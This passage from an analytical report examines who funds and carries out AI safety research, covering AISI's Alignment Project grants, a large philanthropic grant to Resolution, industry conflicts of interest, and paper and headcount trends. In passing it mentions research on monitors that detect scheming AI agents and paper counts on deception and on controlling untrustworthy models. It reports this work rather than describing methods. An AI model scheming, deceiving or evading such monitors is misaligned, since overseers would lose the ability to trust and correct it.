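The payment schedule also favours established organisations. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on its progress. A nonprofit spending a £450,000 grant evenly over one year would spend £37,500 a month. If AISI pays for each month 30 days after it ends, the nonprofit needs £75,000 of its own money to cover costs until the first payment arrives. A university can cover that easily, but a new group with two employees may have to borrow it or ask for one payment in advance, which AISI allows in exceptional cases. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, also paid in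 arrears and was open only to academic institutions and nonprofits (UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*).

Companies could also apply to the Alignment Project, but some would receive an investment in exchange for part ownership instead of a grant. A small company might accept those terms for research it can sell, but few investors would want a share in a company whose only product is a free safety test.

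AISI gave individual feedback only to shortlisted applicants, so the roughly 700 others did not learn why they were rejected. This is understandable with so many applications, but feedback is most useful to people who have nobody nearby with experience of such grants. Shortlisted applicants got weeks of advice from an expert, which may have helped newcomers more than well-connected researchers.

### Who received the money

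The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, so at least 34 of the 42 countries with applicants had no project funded. This isn't evidence of reviewer bias on its own, because some countries may have sent only one or two applications and part of the money was not open to everyone. Canada, for example, reserved its contribution of up to $1 million for Canadian research.

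Announcements by AISI, Stanford and the research organisation CIFAR, which runs the Canadian part of the programme, describe nine of the projects:

| Project leaders | Organisation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero's researchers | LawZero, a nonprofit | An AI system that checks its own hypotheses and is easier for people to inspect |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Yale and MIT | Rules and incentives that keep AI systems under control |
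| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Stanford | Training methods with more predictable results |
| Ben Van Roy | Stanford | A mathematical model of how training produces a misaligned system |
| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Stanford | The data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Zhijing Jin | University of Toronto | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents |
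| Yonatan Kahn | University of Toronto | Simulated physics data for studying how models learn |
| Linglong Kong | University of Alberta | Whether corrective training after release can be trusted |
| Bei Jiang | University of Alberta | How to estimate the rate of very rare failures |

University researchers lead eight of the nine. The sample can't show the proportion among all 60, because universities are more likely than small nonprofits to announce their grants. Stanford alone won at least three of the 60, or 5% (Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). At least one winner, Ganguli, had already received safety funding from an earlier programme in which Open Philanthropy divided about $15.7 million among university researchers. Early grants often make later ones easier to get.

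The list looks more open when judged by discipline instead of university. Bergemann and Morris are economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour, and Kahn's project applies methods from high-energy physics. AISI said it wanted researchers from many fields, including people who had never considered alignment before, and these grants suggest it found some. But these researchers enter the field with far more resources than a new independent group.

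Most of these projects are also heavy on theory, where a shortage of compute matters least, so a moderate grant is more useful. The Canadian projects each receive C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year, along with computing and expert support, and may get a second year (Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each grant is well below the fund's average but could pay for a postdoctoral researcher.

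One successful theory project can also save other groups money. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. Ruling out a rare failure takes thousands of runs. If the tools cut that number by a factor of ten, every group that tests for such failures could benefit, including those whose applications AISI rejected.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists every recipient of the Systemic Safety Grants. Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects, if the first organisation listed for each project is counted as its lead. The Alan Turing Institute (a national research institute), Newton's Tree (a health technology company) and the research centre of the government's Health and Safety Executive lead the other three. Oxford leads three projects, and Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each, so these three universities lead 35% of the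 projects.

All 20 lead organisations are British, although the programme also accepted applications from abroad. Only two projects have foreign partners, one in Canada and one in Australia. The list includes no independent researchers. But Coventry, Ulster and East Anglia each lead a project, so the money did not go only to the most famous universities. Capping grants at £200,000 let AISI spread the money across more groups.

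### The second round

When AISI announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it promised that applications for another round would open in the summer. In March, UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. AISI had changed its plans by August, and UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes.

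This uncertainty hurts small groups more than large ones. A university can keep paying a professor until the next call for applications, but a nonprofit that depends on one grant after another may lose its staff. AISI recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it funded them directly, so some could end before another round opens. Rejected applicants are also worse off than they expected, because AISI had told them they could improve their proposals and try again. Of these applicants, 41 had already spent weeks on full applications.

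If the new programmes are purely academic, people outside universities may find it harder to take part than in 2025. AISI has not yet published enough detail to tell.

### One grant of $160 million

Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to use AI agents to speed up research on the theory of alignment and to test it with careful experiments. Resolution describes its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving as putting such research on a "(closer to) even footing with the frontier labs". The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how successfully Resolution hires and how much compute it needs.

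The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. Resolution could therefore receive more than four times as much as those 60 projects combined, or about ten times as much as Open Philanthropy's earlier programme for university researchers.

Resolution is still small compared with a frontier laboratory. The rough estimate from Anthropic's accounts was that the company spent $270 million on safety compute in six months. Resolution's whole grant is about 60% of that and must also pay for staff. The grant could bring it close to a laboratory's resources for the work Resolution plans to do, which is theory and small or medium experiments. It has ruled out large training runs.

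Whether such a grant reduces inequality depends on the measure. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of money for safety research and ten nonprofits have 10 units each. A funder then adds 100 units:

| | Before | 100 units divided equally | 100 units to one nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-funded nonprofit | 10 | 20 | 110 |
| Nonprofits' share of all money | 9.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Laboratory against best-funded nonprofit | 100:1 | 50:1 | 9:1 |
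| Best-funded nonprofit against the others | 1:1 | 1:1 | 11:1 |

Both ways of giving out the money raise the nonprofits' combined share by the same amount. Giving it all to one nonprofit brings that nonprofit much closer to the laboratory but puts it far ahead of the other nine, which are no closer to the laboratory than before.

Resolution argues that some research needs a critical mass of people who talk to each other constantly. Thirty researchers in one organisation can form 435 pairs, while ten separate groups of three contain only 30. This comparison overstates the advantage, because most of the 435 pairs will never work together and researchers in different groups can also cooperate. But a large group can also afford shared engineers, and experiments that would use up a small group's whole budget.

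Speed is another advantage. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The Alignment Project took nearly seven months from its launch to announce its awards, though it had promised applicants an answer after less than four. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, as both Resolution and its funder consider possible, months of delay would significantly reduce the time left for safety research.

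Small grants do better when nobody knows which idea will work. If each of n independent projects succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 60 projects and a 2% chance for each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. A single large project would need a 70% chance to match that. The comparison is fair only if a small project can achieve the same result as the large one. If the problem needs a team of fifty and a large computing budget, each small project's chance is close to zero, and funding sixty of them hardly helps. The calculation also assumes that the projects fail for different reasons, which is less likely if they all share the same mistaken theory.

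The disagreement is therefore partly about the type of research. Unfamiliar theories are cheap to explore and likely to fail, which favours many small grants. A large grant is easier to justify for a research programme that already has a promising method and needs engineers and tokens to carry it out. Resolution's programme has some features of both, since it relies on AI agents to make progress on theoretical problems that people haven't yet solved.

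### Large grants and the people they hire

Resolution pays much more than universities and nonprofits usually do, though it can't offer shares like those of a frontier laboratory. Outside research gains skilled people if Resolution recruits from the laboratories, but if it recruits from small nonprofits and universities, those groups lose people they may be unable to replace, and the number of outside researchers stays the same. The conditional $52 million gives Resolution a reason to hire quickly, but there are no figures yet on whom it has hired.

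Resolution will pass on some of its money to other researchers and to shared infrastructure that it uses. It describes this share as small but doesn't give an amount. Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first, so if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Resolution would quickly have to find other money for a large staff. Sixty projects with several funders are less exposed to a change in one funder's priorities, although they all depended on a single programme that may not return.

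Resolution's grant is part of a wider move towards larger grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover much more than the alignment projects in Transformer's estimate of $12 million. The grant to Resolution is Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety. The funder has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

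Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its work is staff time, not money. That by itself pushes a funder towards large grants, because a large grant takes more time to investigate than a small one, but not thirty times as much. To give away $1 billion a year, it would have to make nearly 1,700 grants of about $600,000, the Alignment Project's average, but only 50 grants of $20 million.

Coefficient Giving has also cut the number of people who have to approve a grant, so a typical one now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Fast decisions save applicants months of uncertainty and reduce paperwork, but they may also favour people the grantmakers already know, because a stranger's record takes longer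 to check. An open call like AISI's is slower but gives strangers a definite way to apply.

These figures and reasons come from Coefficient Giving, which naturally presents the change as an improvement. It acknowledges that it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its top priorities. It also runs Project Tailwind, which looks for people who want to found ambitious new safety organisations. This could bring more people into the field, but the programme isn't aimed at researchers who need $5,000 for one experiment.

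For that researcher, small credits such as those for Tinker may be more useful than anything Coefficient Giving could do for Resolution. A balanced system would need someone willing to make many small grants, even though each takes staff time. Regranting could help, since a funder can give a larger sum to a group that knows the field and let that group divide it.

### Laboratories that fund outside research

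Some of the outside researchers who are supposed to check the frontier laboratories' claims receive money from those laboratories. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's contribution to the Alignment Project did not influence the selection process and only let AISI fund more approved projects.

The timing supports this. Full applications were due in October 2025 and AISI planned to decide in November, but OpenAI was not named as a funder until February 2026. The reviewers had probably ranked the projects by then. OpenAI's £5.6 million was about a fifth of the fund, enough for 12 average-sized projects. The original £15 million would have paid for only 33, so the late funders greatly increased the number of researchers who received grants.

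Anthropic's position was different because it belonged to the coalition from the start. Under the guidance, every funder could score applications by its own criteria. There seems to be no public record of whether Anthropic did so or whether its scores changed any decision. The rule may have had a harmless purpose, such as letting Canada pick Canadian projects, but the independent panel may not have been the only judge. AISI could clear this up by publishing how each funder used the rule.

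A funder could also influence what researchers publish. AISI told applicants that it would decide on publication restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money, and advised them to ask before releasing results. It expected ordinary reporting rules to apply to most grants and saw more potential for conflict in projects with private investors. Researchers own what they produce, and the Alignment Project receives a free licence to use it. A written right to publish without approval would be safer for a laboratory's critics than a case-by-case decision.

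Funders can also influence research by choosing topics, without interfering in any single grant. In its announcement, OpenAI argues that laboratories are uniquely placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams are well placed to explore theory and unusual ideas. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president of research, also said the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions (Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*).

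This division of labour is sensible for producing new ideas but poor for checking the laboratories, because the tests that outsiders most need to run are often those on frontier models. None of the nine projects described above sets out to test a particular company's product. AISI chose the fund's priorities before OpenAI joined and asked for ways to prevent harm, not for audits, so the absence of such tests isn't good evidence of OpenAI's influence. A group that wants to audit a laboratory will therefore have to look for money elsewhere.

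Small, specialised fields produce conflicts of interest even without the companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists Yoshua Bengio among the expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's research focus, and LawZero, which he founded, received one of the grants. Another adviser is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. AISI says that its reviewers took conflicts of interest into account and that a separate panel assessed the applications. The advisers may have had no part in the decisions, but an applicant who knows none of them could reasonably want to see how AISI handled such cases.

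A pooled fund protects researchers better than money directly from one company, because several funders share the cost, a government institute manages the grants, and no single laboratory can end the programme by leaving. A laboratory that supports a group directly can decline to renew the group's credits, just as it can end an evaluator's access.

A single group can also depend on the industry for both funding and access. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and philanthropists set up together, gave Apollo Research a grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Apollo was one of 11 recipients, which together received more than $5 million in that round. It is now also one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so it relies on that company for access. Apollo therefore has both funding and access to lose,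 though neither tie shows that it has softened its findings.

Refusing all industry money would leave outside researchers with less to spend and more dependent on a few philanthropists. Industry money and philanthropy may also become harder to tell apart. Resolution expects large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. These donors need not follow either company's wishes, but much of their money comes from the companies' success. If the companies lose value, the groups that check them could lose funding.

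## Whether participation has widened

The number of people and papers in AI safety research has grown quickly since 2022. It is less clear who the newcomers are, and whether free tools or grants brought them in.

### Counting the people

One person's estimates suggest that technical AI safety research grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, counting two half-time researchers as one. Staff in related non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, rose from about 100 to 500.

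The 2025 figure comes from a list of 70 technical organisations and research groups. Its compiler found them with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and used their websites to estimate how many people each one had. The active groups had an estimated 620 people in total.

More than half of the 70 entries have five people or fewer, and 30 started in 2023 or later. Those 30 employ about 240 people, nearly all of the increase in headcount since 2022. Most of the growth came from new organisations, though not all are small or poor. AISI, METR and Goodfire employ 110 of the 240.

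Some of the apparent growth comes from the newer list including organisations that the old one missed. A curve fitted to the new data rises by 21% a year. Working back from 620 at that rate gives about 350 people in 2022. The field therefore probably grew by a factor of about 1.8 in three years, slightly less than the doubling that the two estimates suggest.

The list also counts some people twice and omits others. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. The list leaves out many people who study safety in university departments or companies that don't call themselves safety organisations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, commented that the group had about 18 technical staff, while the list gave it 10. He also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, and he expected the omissions to outweigh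 the overcounting.

The figures for frontier laboratories are especially doubtful. The list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, together about a seventh of the field. But about 70 people may have joined Anthropic through its fellowship alone. Some of them joined after the count or do other work, but 40 still looks low. The list is therefore poor evidence of what share of the field works outside the laboratories, though it is reasonable evidence that more groups do safety research than in 2022.

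### Counting the papers

Conference papers offer a second measure that doesn't depend on what an organisation calls itself. A 2026 analysis covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers as safety research.

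| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences grew a lot, but their growth accounts for little of the rise in safety papers. If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have published about 40 safety papers in 2026.

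Classification errors probably explain little of it either. Suppose the model wrongly labels a fixed fraction of other papers as safety research. It found only 9 safety papers among 2,701 in 2019, so that fraction can't be much above 0.33%. At that rate, it would mislabel about 40 papers in 2026. But the fraction may have risen, because authors now have more reason to mention safety in an abstract, and the model reads only the abstract, so it could count papers that are mostly about something else.

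Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew more than fifteenfold, while the headcount roughly doubled. A difference this large suggests that many of the authors work in places the headcount doesn't cover, although some people may also have become more productive or given an old topic a new name.

The same analysis supports this. It searched each safety paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked every match. Of about 2,300 papers with available full text, roughly 600 had a connection to a name on the list. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or about 16%, in 2026. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

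Most recent safety papers therefore come from researchers with no visible tie to the established safety organisations. This is the best evidence that entry has widened, but it doesn't show that the newcomers lack resources, since they may work at rich universities or large technology companies.

### Who stands behind the papers

The ranking of organisations depends on whether one counts the papers they led or all the papers their researchers helped write. MATS led the most papers, with 48, ahead of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Google DeepMind researchers helped write 107 papers, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

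The rules for the first ranking favour MATS. A fellowship counts as the leader of a paper even if only the acknowledgments mention it, while a company counts only if its own researchers led the work. They are also lenient towards Mila. Still, the difference between Google DeepMind's 42 and 107 suggests that laboratory employees often join papers that other people lead, perhaps as mentors. This gives outside researchers experience and contacts, and gives the laboratory some influence over what outsiders study.

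Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, or about 5% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, appears in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. If these figures are representative, philanthropic support for published safety research depends heavily on one funder. They also suggest that philanthropists directly paid for little of the growth, although authors don't always thank a funder, and a grant for training or software can help people other than its recipients.

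The papers' subjects fit what researchers with little compute can do. Interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457) make up almost half the total, and much of that work is possible with small open-weight models. Tests of dangerous capabilities account for 55 papers, scheming and deception for 34, and the control of possibly untrustworthy models for 9.

Cost alone does not explain these low numbers. Control is a young subject, and the analysis leaves out reports, workshop papers and preprints, where a large part of safety research appears. Groups such as METR and AISI, for example, publish much of their work as reports on their own websites.

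### What share the smaller groups have

At most 232 of about 2,300 papers in the conference data, or 10%, have an author from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The number is lower if any paper has authors from more than one of these laboratories. Outside researchers, in the broad sense, write most of the safety papers at these conferences.

The remaining 90% includes everyone from Stanford to a student with one graphics card. Measuring whether the smaller groups' share of the papers has grown would require sorting authors by country and by the size or rank of their institution. Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown for safety papers. It would not be hard to make, because the list of papers is public and most papers give their authors' affiliations.

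The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries, but the winners came from only eight, which suggests that interest is more widely spread than money. A breakdown of papers by country could show whether researchers in the other countries publish safety work without a grant.

A paper count also gives every paper the same weight. A 10% share of papers doesn't measure the laboratories' share of compute or of the findings that change how companies build models. A laboratory may publish its most expensive tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, rather than at a conference.

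### Why growth doesn't show what caused it

Testbeds, grants and papers all multiplied in the same years, but other changes in that period could also explain the growth in papers. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew wide public interest to language models. Models became capable enough for their failures to matter, and philanthropic funding for the whole field rose sharply. Any of these could have brought in new researchers even without free tools.

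Safety's share of accepted papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. AISI released Inspect in May 2024, after the deadlines for two of the three conferences and in the same month as the third, so it can't have caused that jump. The first Alignment Project grants came too late to affect the 2026 papers in the table, which had already been submitted. Open-weight models had appeared early enough to help, and Inspect may have contributed to the growth in 2025 and 2026.

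Grants are also hard to evaluate because funders choose people who would probably have done well anyway, so comparing winners with losers exaggerates what the money achieved. Across six research funders in Europe and North America, 26% of applicants who won an early-career grant later received another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who lost. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point difference therefore reflected differences between the applicants rather than the effect of the first grant.

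Nobody seems to have made a comparison like this for AI safety. Researchers in other sciences have studied three similar changes with methods that come much closer to showing cause and effect.

### Cheaper satellite images

Landsat, a US satellite programme, has taken pictures of the Earth since 1972. From 1985 to 1995, a private operator charged $4,400 per image and didn't allow buyers to share their images. When the government took the programme back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) used this change to study how cheaper data affects research.

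The average study covered three places and needed at least two images of each to measure change. Six images cost $26,400 before 1995 and $15,000 afterwards. Ten groups that shared the same six images would pay $1,500 each, so sharing could save far more than the lower price did.

To separate the effect of access from growing interest in the environment, Nagaraj and colleagues used an accident of the weather. Clouds and technical faults had left some areas with many good images and others with few, and cheaper access should matter more where there are more images. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and compared blocks that had above-median coverage in 1985 (A) with the others (B):

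> effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that changed research on both kinds of block equally.

The improved access roughly tripled the number of papers per block and increased the number of highly cited papers about sixfold. The absolute numbers were small, averaging 0.15 papers per block each year. Landsat research also grew disproportionately compared with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science.

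Most of the growth came from researchers with fewer resources. Universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world gained more than the top 50, and poorer countries gained more than rich ones.

The newcomers also studied different places and subjects. Papers by teams with no earlier Landsat user were 15% more likely to study a place that nobody had studied with Landsat before. One Chinese study used the images to track a disease that freshwater snails spread in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might have ignored. The evidence on new places is weaker than the evidence on the number of papers because it doesn't use the comparison between blocks.

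### Easier access to research mice

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice for research, Cre-lox and Onco. Scientists had to buy expensive licences and report to the company every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Under agreements that DuPont signed with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999, academics only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse.

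*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that the agreements encouraged new researchers to enter and explore more varied subjects. The agreements didn't reduce the creation of new mice, which could have happened if openness made inventing them less profitable.

The effect sizes here come from an earlier version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues' working paper *Of Mice and Academics* (2009). Its sample is 2,171 mice, each paired with the article that first described it. Scientists who use a mouse usually cite that article, so citations roughly measure use. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the other 2,041 served as a comparison group.

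| Citations per year | Change due to the agreements |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| From senior authors who had never cited that mouse | +38% |
| From senior authors who had cited it before | +13%, not statistically significant |
| From institutions that had never cited that mouse | +27% |
| From institutions that had cited it before | +13% |

The effect also grew with time, from 22% in the first three years after an adjustment period to 43% later. Groups need time to hear about a new tool, learn to use it and publish, so a study of Inspect or Petri only a year or two after its release could miss much of the effect.

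This study counts researchers as new the first time they cite a particular mouse, even if they are famous Harvard professors. Its results show that open access brings new people into a line of research, but not that those people had few resources. The satellite study is better evidence on that point.

### Winning an early grant

In the Netherlands, recent PhDs can apply for a €250,000 personal grant called a Veni. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used a regression-discontinuity design to compare applicants who ranked just above the funding line with those just below it. Reviewers had given the two groups almost the same scores, so luck largely decided who got the money.

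Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much money from other grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The winners were also more likely to win a grant for mid-career researchers (26% versus 10%) and to be full professors by 2018 (28% versus 19%).

Part of the reason is that fewer of the early losers applied for the mid-career grant, 40% compared with 59% of the early winners. Dividing the success rates by these application rates shows that 25% of the early losers who applied were successful, compared with 44% of the early winners who applied. If the early losers had applied at the same rate as the early winners, and the extra applicants had been as good as those who did apply, about 15% of the early losers would have won the grant instead of 10%, closing nearly a third of the gap.

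Bol and colleagues found that the early grant changed who had money later, but they found no sign that it led to more publications or citations. This is a problem for any funder who counts surviving grantees as proof of success.

The comparison across six funders suggests that the Dutch effect was unusually large. It found a difference of about 2 percentage points among applicants near the funding line, much smaller than the 16 points that Bol and colleagues found. This estimate is uncertain because only 1,699 applicants were that close to the line. But the comparison also found that losers were less likely to apply again. An average applicant who won had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29% for one who lost. Winners didn't get higher scores from reviewers the next time.

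A competition can therefore increase participation among winners while reducing it among losers. The Alignment Project turned away most of its applicants and may not hold a second round. If some of the rejected researchers go back to other subjects, the fund's effect on entry will be smaller than one would expect from its 60 awards. Bol and colleagues recommend telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which costs a funder almost nothing.

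### What carries over to AI safety

The satellite study applies least where research needs new model runs. Someone has to pay for an image only once, and then any number of scientists can use it. If k groups share the cost F of preparing a test, and each then makes n runs at m per run, each group pays

> F/k + m × n

For a satellite image, m is close to zero, so the cost per group keeps falling as more groups join. For an agent test, the second term doesn't shrink. Suppose preparing a test costs $50,000 and each group needs 20 runs at $500 each. A group working alone would pay $60,000. If ten groups shared the preparation, each would pay $15,000. With a thousand groups, each would pay $10,050, of which $10,000 is for its own runs and can't be reduced by sharing.

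The threefold rise in Landsat papers is therefore probably too optimistic a forecast for testbeds like Petri. It is a better guide to the effects of sharing finished results, such as HAL's logs, or trained tools, such as Gemma Scope. But these lose value faster than satellite images, because a record of how a 2024 model behaved becomes less useful each year for understanding the newest models, whereas a 1985 image of a forest becomes more useful as the forest changes.

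The case of the engineered mice is closer to the problem of access. DuPont's licences, like AI companies' terms of service, made researchers depend on a company's permission, and much of the burden was legal rather than technical. The study therefore supports a safe harbour for researchers who test public models. It is harder to apply to model weights, which, unlike mice, could help someone carry out a cyberattack and may require thousands of chips to study.

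The Dutch evidence applies more directly, since AI safety funders also rank proposals and look at past success. But the Netherlands has one main programme for young scientists, while a safety researcher who loses one competition can apply to a fellowship, a company or another philanthropist, so a single rejection may do less harm.

In all three fields studied, nobody was rapidly improving a private version of the same tool. DuPont, for example, did not have a better mouse every six months. The studies can show that openness brings people in, but not whether newcomers can keep up with a leader whose resources triple in a year.

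### Open to all, made by a few

The evidence on openness from machine learning is less encouraging. In 2021, Koch and colleagues studied the datasets that researchers in the field use and found that a small number of institutions had created most of the popular ones, even though the datasets were open to anyone.

This seems to conflict with the Landsat study, where data from a single source led to more varied research. The difference is probably that scientists can use the same satellite image for different questions, such as measuring a glacier or looking for snails, while a machine-learning dataset often comes with a task and a score. Researchers need to use the same task and score as everyone else to compare their results, so whoever makes the dataset has a large say in what counts as progress.

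Safety testbeds include both types. Inspect's software and Pythia's models resemble the satellite images, since users decide what to ask. The ready-made tests in Inspect Evals and Petri's standard scoring dimensions are more like the datasets. If a hundred new groups all ran Petri with its original settings, more groups would be taking part, but Anthropic and Meridian Labs would still mostly choose the questions. Researchers could detect this by counting who wrote the tests, but not by counting papers.

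### Entry, share and gap across the field

There is strong evidence that entry has widened. The headcount and the conference papers both support this, and they come from different data with different flaws. Testbeds and grants plausibly contributed, because openness widened entry in two other sciences, but there is no direct evidence of how much. Much of the growth in papers would probably have happened without the testbeds and grants.

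Whether participation has widened depends on which share one measures. Researchers outside the established safety organisations write most of the safety papers at the main conferences, and those organisations' share has fallen from about half to a sixth. The early figure rests on only nine papers, but the later one is reliable enough. It is unknown whether small universities and poorer countries have gained. Their share of resources may well have fallen, since much of the new philanthropic money goes to a few large organisations.

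There is no sign that the gap with the laboratories has narrowed. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, is on track to roughly triple its commitments to AI safety from 2025 to 2026, but OpenAI's spending on compute is on track to roughly triple too. That spending was about 47 times as large as Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025 and is about 50 times as large in 2026. The comparison is rough at best, because the two sums pay for different things and some of the grants cover several years.

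### A study that could settle the question

A funder could measure the effect of its grants by following applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cutoff, as Bol and colleagues did. Before the first awards, it would record each applicant's compute, staff and earlier funding. Three years later, it would check which applicants still do safety research, how large their experiments are and whether other groups use their results.

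The main difficulty is numbers. Suppose 40% of the narrow losers and 60% of the narrow winners are still in the field after three years. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of applicants needed on each side is about

> n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.6, that gives 94 people on each side of the funding cutoff. The Alignment Project can't supply that many, because it turned down only 41 of its shortlisted applicants, and not all of them narrowly missed funding. If each competition had 15 suitable people on each side of the cutoff, the study would need seven competitions. Several funders would have to keep their scores in a common format and pool them.

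The study could not detect a much smaller effect, such as a difference between 18% and 20%, because it would need about 6,000 people on each side, several times as many as the whole field employs. Testing whether grants help poorly resourced groups 20 points more than others would also take about four times as many applicants, or about 750 instead of 188 with the numbers above.

A lottery would give more convincing evidence than a funding line, because selection boards sometimes overrule the scores. A funder could ask reviewers only to remove weak proposals, then draw the winners at random from the rest. Small computing credits would suit this well. Giving $5,000 each to 100 of 200 eligible groups would cost $500,000, or 0.05% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. The other 100 groups could receive the same credits a year later, though that would limit the clean comparison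 between funded and unfunded groups to the first year.

Testbeds need a different study design because anyone can download them, and the mouse study suggests one. Volunteers have converted published safety tests to Inspect one after another, and users normally cite each test's original paper. Researchers could compare the change in citations after each conversion with the change over the same period for similar tests not yet converted. They could then check whether the additional users came from institutions that had never worked on safety, and how much compute those institutions had. Maintainers may convert the most promising tests first, so the researchers would have to check that citations to both groups of tests had been following the same trend before conversion.

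Neither design would measure the gap between outside researchers and the laboratories, because laboratories don't apply for these grants and can use every free tool. Measuring it would require someone to record how many runs and tokens outside safety studies use each year, and companies would have to publish the same figures for their own studies.
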